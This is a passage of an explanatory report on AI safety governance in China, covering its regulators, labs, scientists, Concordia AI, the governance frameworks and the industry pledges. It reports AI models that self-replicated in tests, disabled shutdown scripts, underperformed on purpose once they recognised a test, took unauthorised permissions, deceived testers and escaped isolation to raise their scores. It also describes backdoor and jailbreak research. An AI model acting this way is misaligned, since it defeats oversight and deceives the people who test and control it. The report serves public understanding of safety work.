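# AI safety in Chinese companies and civil society: the risks they discuss and the governance they have adopted

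## Who discusses AI safety in China, and the rules companies already face

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether people misuse a system or it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. In China, people work on it in technology companies, state-backed laboratories, universities, standards committees and a handful of independent groups. Since about 2023, more of them have discussed catastrophic risks, such as that a very capable model could help someone make a biological weapon or that people could lose control of it. Companies have responded with pledges, tests, delayed releases and internal policies, most of them voluntary. The government already decides which chatbots may open to the public and, to a large degree, which answers they may give.

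### Developers, laboratories and state bodies

Five of the main developers were large companies long before they built language models. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud business and makes the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, Baidu runs a search engine, ByteDance developed TikTok, and Huawei makes telephone networks and AI chips. Four younger companies depend far more on their models. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model called R1. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and MiniMax makes language and video models.

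Publicly funded laboratories do much of the safety research, above all the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Groups at Tsinghua, Fudan, Peking and Zhejiang universities also publish safety research, sometimes with co-authors from Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance. Some of the country's leading AI thinkers have built the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that is a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins.

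The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator. It guides TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes technical standards and guidance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state-affiliated think tank that tests models. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, argues that industry urgently needs a systematic plan of action because AI risks are more varied than ordinary cybersecurity problems and harder to test for. CAICT works with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which organised the companies' domestic safety pledge, a counterpart to the international Seoul Commitments.

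Companies help write the rules that apply to them. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to TC260's 2025 guidance on AI risks. More than 200 organisations sent people to a meeting of the committee's working group on AI safety in Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

In much Western usage, "civil society" means organisations independent of both state and business, and few Chinese bodies in this field fit that description. Non-profit organisations need official approval to register, and many industry associations have the backing of a ministry or state institute. Official documents do give such bodies a role. A September 2026 report, CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), describes a division of labour in which government supervises, companies carry the main responsibility, industry regulates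 itself and society provides oversight. In the same report, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said that an association can collect case studies, pass on notices of incidents, and bring users and security firms together to draft standards. His list does not include public criticism of companies or regulators.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise with an office in Beijing, comes closest to the Western idea of civil society. It tests models and publishes research in its own name. It also works inside the official system. TC260 admitted it to the AI safety working group, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a spring 2026 issue of Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China. English-speaking readers get a good part of what they know about the field from that newsletter, so they are often relying on a participant's account. Below, civil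 society means scientists who speak for themselves, non-profit groups like Concordia, and associations whose state ties vary in strength.

### The basic terms, and what open weights change

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers and outside researchers test these models with safety evaluations, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, tends to do it, or refuses when asked to.

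A 2025 experiment at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether 21 language models tend to copy themselves when doing so might seem to solve a problem. In one scenario a system came under sudden heavy load, and in the other the model's own computing resources shrank. The researchers tracked four steps: whether the model judged that it had to intervene, whether it formed the intention to replicate, whether it produced a working copy, and whether it checked that the copy had served its purpose. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, according to a summary in AI Safety in China. Because the scenarios gave the models a motive to replicate, the figure measures their behaviour under that pressure and not how often they would replicate in ordinary use.

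Self-replication matters because it could contribute to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The term covers everything from a small lapse to a catastrophe. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, grades the severity from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of risk. The American evaluation group METR introduced the underlying idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with a published policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese companies.

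Open weights matter more in China than anywhere else. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they are open when the developer publishes them. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that once the weights are published, anyone can run the model outside the developer's app and adapt it to new uses. Users can, for example, train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall the files or fix every copy.

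Chinese companies lead in open models. Chan, in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, names Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai among the firms that overwhelmingly dominate them. In mid-July 2026 Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Within a day it led a widely watched ranking for front-end programming, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, as The Wire China reported in *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Moonshot planned to release the full weights by 27 July, according to Scientific American. A model of that size needs many expensive chips, so in practice only companies, institutes and well-funded groups can run it. Smaller open models don't have this barrier.

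Chinese firms defend releasing open models partly on safety grounds. They argue that security teams can inspect an open model, change it and use it to protect their own networks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But in a test covered in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 was only months behind the best American models in ability and far behind them in safety.

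The Chinese government has so far allowed companies to release open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers from these three releases that officials found the risk tolerable, but the releases don't show how officials would treat a stronger model. AI Safety in China wrote in October 2026 that China's new export controls on AI did not mean the end of open weights.

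### What the law already requires

Before launching a model in China, a company must file it with the CAC and meet the regulator's standards. A standard in force since 1 November 2025 sets out much of the work, and the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, has described it in detail. The developer must filter its training data, keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh the bank at least monthly. The questions must cover every language and type of output the service offers, and the developer needs safeguards against 31 listed risks.

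Providers have also long had to label AI-generated content so that people can recognise it, and technical standards for the labels took effect in 2025. China has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sees a shift in 2026 from regulating the output of AI systems to regulating their actions.

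Two sets of rules from April 2026 add to companies' obligations. One covers AI companions, services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Since 15 July 2026, providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, and they must step in when a user appears to be at risk of suicide. The other requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects also need a further round of expert review. Depending on how regulators apply it, the ethics rule could cover dangerous research inside a company well before any product exists.

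TC260 has also published emergency guidelines that sort incidents into four levels of severity and call for service providers to prepare response teams, run drills and report significant cases to regulators. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control. The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI but, again, no new duties for developers.

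In the journal *Science*, a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts, including Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek, explained that the rules apply to providers of AI services and exempt both scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. This leaves a large gap, because a company that publishes a model's weights without running a public service avoids most of the rules, even though it cannot take the weights back once they are published. The experts presented the exemption as good for innovation, but they also acknowledged that misuse of open models could bring "extreme risks" and recommended more caution with frontier models.

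### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, which is mostly about accidents and unintended harm, and security, which is about hostile people and threats to the state. The official English titles of TC260's guidance use "safety", but its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers far more than an English-speaking engineer would expect from that word. The framework lists false answers and poisoned training data as risks, along with threats to "ideological security" and foreign export restrictions that cut off the supply of chips. The 2026 version kept the complaint about export restrictions.

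Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in 2025 that Western researchers had overlooked this difference when they welcomed growing agreement with China on AI risk. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first among the 31 risks that developers must guard against. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the industry pledge on AI safety contributed to the standard. Colville concluded that the pledge probably uses "safety" primarily in the Party's sense.

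Colville also asked models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised government policy, while Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes and then added official ones. A few questions are not enough to establish how common such answers are. At least one of the DeepSeek answers came through an outside provider rather than the company's own app, which suggests that training shaped it and that an app filter was not the only cause.

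Chinese institutions also name technical dangers unrelated to political speech, and Chinese researchers test for them, which counts against Colville's argument. The 2024 framework that mentions ideological security also covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and AI that tries to seize control. In 2025 a team from Peking University, other Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton tested AI models that design proteins, using 429 known toxins and viral proteins. The team got past the models' safeguards in up to 70 per cent of attempts. Researchers at South China University of Technology, working on open-weight models, trained one so that fine-tuning it for harmful purposes damages its general ability to follow instructions. Concordia AI's database holds more than 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 to November 2025.

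Both sides have the facts right, and they disagree less than it first appears. Sheehan and Singer belong to the camp that Colville criticised, but in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) they too write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding rules on AI. Those rules mainly cover content, while work on weapons and loss of control depends largely on guidance and on what companies and scientists choose to do. So when a Chinese developer reports that a model has passed a safety test, the result is hard to interpret without seeing the test questions.

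### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the best record of how official thinking about extreme risks has changed. TC260 has issued this non-binding guidance every September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls it a toolbox and compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual.

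Version 1.0, dated 9 September 2024, covers loss of control in a single sentence at the end of its list of risks, under "ethical risks", after the effects of AI on employment and education. TC260 wrote that AI might in future acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". A separate entry on technologies with both civilian and military uses covers biological misuse. TC260 warned there that AI could greatly lower the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training and to get better at tracing what customers use a system for.

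Version 2.0, which followed on 15 September 2025, gives loss of control much more prominence. It adds a governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix that calls for human control systems at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control", in effect an emergency stop. It no longer rules out sudden leaps in intelligence that would leave AI "vying with humanity for control", as translated by Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. It also introduces five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). A system's level depends on its intelligence, its use and the scale of that use.

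Framework 2.0 warns that models learn from very broad collections of text, which can include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can look up further material while they answer. Extremists might use these capabilities to learn how to make such weapons, and even to build one. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models acquire such knowledge in training. The framework's remedy is still to exclude the sensitive data. This is particularly attractive for open models, because the knowledge stays missing even when others run the model without the filters on the company's server.

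Version 2.0 also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Flaws in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and criminals can more easily train malicious versions. Its only proposed response was to strengthen the assessment of such flaws, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that it drew on research institutes, companies and a technical centre of the CAC. The framework lists loss of control among the defects that models already have, alongside false answers. It warns that models pursuing a goal may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people who test them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown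 script and carried on working, deliberately did worse once they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems to raise their scores.

The preface adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, speeding up their own development. The drafters wrote that people need to watch whether its pace and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. They also called for work on shared principles against catastrophic risks and included a separate appendix on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

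The drafters identified the central weakness of open-weight models: others can remove or bypass the safeguards, and no single update can reach every copy. In the same entry, they criticised closed models because the company alone designs the safeguards and outsiders can hardly check them.

Four days before version 3.0 appeared, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

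Guidance of this kind can quickly lead to formal standards. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, described version 3.0 as "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may follow. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. How far this will go for the most extreme risks is less clear. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged in May 2026 that safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not yet made up their minds about it.

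Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CNR that the new framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But in the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, acknowledged that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards.

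## Scientists and non-profit groups raise extreme risks, 2023 to 2026

Chinese scientists were warning of catastrophic AI risk more than a year before TC260 first wrote about loss of control in September 2024. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed it, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Signing did not commit them to any specific action, but it put their concern on public record.

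The worry predates the statement, and Singer and colleagues trace it to a small circle of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles stating that AI should be safe and controllable. In 2021 an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. The binding rules of those years instead covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive content.

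### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023, prominent Chinese scientists met Western colleagues at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, is one of the main conveners. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* lists later sessions in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

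In their first open letter, the participants argued that only "coordinated global action" could keep uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity. Their later statements were more specific. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. They also said that no system should be able to mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. In Venice that September they asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies and to make developers demonstrate that their most capable models were safe. The signatories spoke for themselves and could not bind their governments or the companies.

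Premier Li Qiang had already spoken of red lines at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing session, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Concordia counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024, but only two focused on frontier safety. A separate series on AI and national security produced a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions side by side. China Focus calls this a modest contribution that lets regulators in two systems describe the same thing accurately, which is useful given the confusion that *anquan* alone can cause.

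Western writing on AI risk reaches a wider Chinese public in translations and posts that keep most of the technical argument about dangerous AI but leave out the possible role of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in the danger. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a headhunting firm's translation that changed "CCP" to "large state entities". A Chinese post about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, left out everything about China. The financial news provider Wall Street News published nearly all of an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, including his general argument about authoritarian misuse, but cut the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. Nobody outside these outlets knows whether they acted on instruction or, as one analysis of the *AI 2027* coverage suggests, out of caution.

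### The risks that leading scientists stress

Yao has made the starkest statements. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised his work. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He thought this could happen because of the nature of the machines or because malicious people used them. Yao was speaking at China's main AI gathering, so his remarks are harder to dismiss than statements signed abroad, which may be tailored to a foreign audience.

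Xue Lan, who works in public policy, heads a Tsinghua institute on AI governance and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He, Yao and many Western scientists co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of large-scale misuse and an irreversible loss of human control. He also led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that presents AI safety as a global public good. In this view, every country gains when one country makes AI safer, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others.

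Zeng Yi, who researches brain-inspired AI, raised the possibility of human extinction from AI at the UN Security Council and served on the UN's advisory body on AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zhang's institute has worked on a more immediate problem, the behaviour of AI agents. Its researchers argued that an agent must simultaneously follow human intentions, adapt to changes in its surroundings and stay within limits on its time and money.

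Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds AI models and studies their dangers. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier models, and test results for Chinese and foreign models. Until then, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, there had been limited Chinese work on dangers such as strategic deception by AI systems and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

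### More papers, and little independent money

Technical research grew quickly after 2023. Chinese researchers published nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months, according to Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia counted papers, including preprints, if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and the work concerned large models or AI for scientific research. It excluded the many safety papers on smaller models.

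The largest share of the papers was about alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what people want. Few tried to explain what happens inside large models. Some of the tests addressed extreme risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a benchmark with more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. A group at Tianjin University tested models for signs of power-seeking. Researchers from Peking University and Tencent's WeChat corrupted AI agents that shop online or use software tools by planting hidden triggers, known as backdoors, in them.

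By June 2025 the monthly count of papers had risen to about 36, and in April 2026 it reached 57, according to Concordia's 2026 report as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The April figure is almost four times the early 2024 level, though this compares a single month with a six-month average. Some of the rise probably reflects the spread of large models, since only papers that deal with them are counted. The figures can't show whether the research led any company to change a model.

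Concordia's list of key research groups also grew, from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026. To be listed in 2024, a group needed at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on three or more of the papers. Under such a rule, the list gets longer as more papers are published, even if research is no more widely spread. Twenty of the 28 groups in 2026 were at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about one in ten papers.

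There seems to be very little money for safety research outside such institutions. In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". He blamed limited philanthropy and a shortage of full-time jobs. The available statistics do not show whether he is right. EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, more than three quarters of it from companies. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, but the estimate has no separate figure for AI safety.

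Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner, whose bank account the money must pass through. A 2023 amendment to the Charity Law added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Corvino argues that these conditions favour work inside established institutions, while commercial safety firms need paying customers. In their *Science* article, Yao, Xue and their co-authors had asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. No published figure shows how close China is to that share.

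The shortage of independent funding also affects which questions researchers can ask. A university group can earn academic credit by publishing a new attack on a language model. Researchers who follow one company's conduct for years, or check whether it keeps its promises, earn less academic credit and may upset a partner or employer. Concordia AI does some of this monitoring from outside the universities.

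### Concordia AI

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. Kwan Yee Ng oversees its international work on safety and governance. The organisation is a social enterprise, a term that describes its purpose but not its ownership or funding.

Much of Concordia's work involves explaining China to foreigners. Tse shared its first survey of Chinese AI safety with participants at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Concordia's staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by American developers. Ng helped write the International AI Safety Report. Inside China, Concordia holds a forum at the World AI Conference each summer. In 2026 the speakers included Bengio, Zhou and Xue, and topics included open weights and AI that improves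 itself, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia has also written a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and runs a platform that tests released models.

Concordia argues that China takes AI safety seriously. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Tse, lists his *Time* article "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." But Concordia also publishes findings that do not support this view. Its 2024 report noted that safety projects set up by several influential industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security. In May 2026, Concordia announced that safeguards against misuse were improving in the models it tested, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

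In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, drawing on a Politico report). The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

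According to Ng, the American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing the development of advanced AI if the United States did the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Concordia could pass on what it heard in Beijing and Shanghai, but it could not promise anything on behalf of a Chinese company or the government. The visit shows that people at a leading American developer will still listen to a small Chinese organisation while Washington is tightening restrictions on Chinese technology.

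### How scientists built a counterpart to the British and American institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, which China attended. Several scientists in the international dialogues wanted a Chinese equivalent. The American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2024, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision system. Its decision did not mention an institute, but supporters of one could cite it.

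Singer and colleagues describe the months of competition that followed, when institutions sprang up in Beijing and Shanghai and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi was among the most active. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and a slide he showed at the United Nations in September described a national research network as roughly the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which serves the city government and appears to run safety tests on Chinese models.

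The result was a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), so the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. The association first appeared publicly in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. It includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and other bodies. The China Center for Information Industry Development, which is part of the industry ministry, is a surprising member because it has done little on AI policy. It may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industrial development among the many members concerned with safety. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou are among the association's leading figures, and Tsinghua provides its address and telephone number.

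The name itself is a compromise, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The launch document also differs between the two languages. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text calls for early warning but does not mention thresholds. The difference matters because setting a threshold requires deciding in advance how much risk is too much. Both versions call for scientific agreement on red lines and for the means to stop dangerous models from spreading.

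Fu Ying, the association's main public voice, disagrees with Bengio about open models. Bengio has warned that publishing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. In an article on the launch, Fu accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Chinese developers defend their open models with a similar argument.

The British institute started with a yearly budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack, and does its own research. The American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, also tests models. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own in October 2025, and its website was only in English. Some of its members test models as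 separate institutions, but the association has no evident role in deciding what they test or what happens when a model fails.

CnAISDA can represent China abroad and advise the government at home. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese contact and a way to discuss frontier risks with Chinese experts outside the United Nations, where the Chinese government usually prefers to deal with such questions. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs the association. Contact with American organisations is harder because in March 2025 the United States put a CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers. The listing does not forbid conversation, but it makes American organisations wary of technical work with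 the academy.

### Serious commitment or talk

Writing for Carnegie in June 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's domestic influence by how seriously China's top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the World AI Conference that July, and whether concrete commitments followed. The AI Frontiers essay, which condenses the same research, revisited the question in October. The two publications are therefore one assessment made at two dates rather than two independent opinions.

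The scientists behind CnAISDA had warned of catastrophic risks for years and appeared sincere. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that one of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in January 2025. In April the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

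The government's priorities gave reason for doubt. In Carnegie's view, it supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. At home it was pressing companies to develop AI quickly and spread it through the economy. An association with no domestic duties fits both aims, since it gives China a voice on safety without slowing any Chinese developer.

Both camps could find support in the July conference. CnAISDA hosted the event's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. China also issued a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* said it was unclear how they would be implemented. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory published frontier-risk tests that used software from the British institute.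 In October AI Frontiers called these tests promising but judged that CnAISDA itself had taken little substantive action.

The association won attention, but it did not secure a requirement that companies submit their models for testing, so it failed the more demanding half of Carnegie's test. This reflects the scientists' limited power more than any lack of sincerity. They could put loss of control on the programme of a national conference, but they could not make developers act on it.

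Official opinion has since moved further towards theirs, though unevenly. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) pointed out that the article did not call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

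The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reported that many people in China find doomsday warnings remote and distinctly Western, partly because they trust the state to keep control. They believe the authorities could shut down an out-of-control AI system, cut off the internet and detain those responsible. This confidence has some basis, since the Chinese state can order a company to shut down a service faster than most governments can. But that power would help less with a model whose weights are already on computers abroad, or a system that hides what it is doing until it is too late to intervene.

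The evidence about developers is mixed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* disputes the common American claim that China does not care about safety. Its host spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing. But nine months earlier, AI Frontiers had found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, while compliance elsewhere was patchy. The two accounts are compatible if researchers and policy experts are more concerned about safety than the people who decide what a company builds and when it releases a model.

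## The industry alliance's safety commitments

Chinese developers have signed two voluntary safety pledges. One came out of the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the industry alliance, the AIIA, launched the other that December. Far more Chinese companies signed the domestic pledge, which commits them to less.

### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Seoul Commitments. The signatories included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and one Chinese developer, Zhipu. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, their main promises were to assess the risks of their models at every stage of development and use, set thresholds for the most severe risks, explain how they would keep their models below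 those thresholds, and keep investing in their ability to test models.

Under the strictest commitment, a company that could not keep a risk below its threshold would, in extreme cases, "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (quoted in MLex, 2025). Signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks covering these commitments, which the organisers expected before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company could choose its own thresholds, so a company with lenient ones could still comply, but it would have to publish them.

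Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached others before the summit, but cautions that their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. Alibaba and Tencent, which had both invested in Zhipu, did not sign. Singer also notes that China tends to launch a domestic version of an idea before it joins an international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley summit declaration. The other companies may therefore have been waiting for a Chinese pledge.

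Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, makes open models. The British government added both companies to its page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI, which brought the total to 20 signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI had already signed the AIIA's pledge.

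Of the three companies, only Zhipu is the subject of conflicting evidence about whether it published the framework it had promised. In October 2025, AI Frontiers found no Chinese signatory in compliance. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded Zhipu's framework as published and its implementation as in progress. The institute based at least some of these ratings on companies' answers to a survey, so Zhipu's own account may explain the difference. It did not rate MiniMax or 01.AI, so AI Frontiers' negative finding is the best evidence on them for 2025. Both had signed too late to write a serious framework before the Paris summit, but that does not explain why AI Frontiers still found them out of compliance eight months later.

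### The alliance and the companies that signed

The AIIA dates from 2017 and counts leading technology companies and universities among its members. The industry ministry guides it, and CAICT runs its secretariat. Its earlier pledges include a draft on self-discipline in the AI industry, which it published in May 2019 for a month of public comment, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). Singer writes that the work of AIIA groups in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's later binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies may therefore one day have to obey what they write in an AIIA pledge, which gives them reason to take it seriously and to keep its wording mild.

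The alliance announced its safety pledge on 24 December 2024 with 17 signatories. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax signed, and ByteDance took part through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. Other signatories include the image-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, the security firm 360 and two state-owned telephone operators. Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

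Moonshot is the most obvious absence from the pledge. It was not among the first 17 signatories or the five companies that had joined by July 2025. Those five are the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment maker ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, none of which is a leading developer of language models.

### The six commitments

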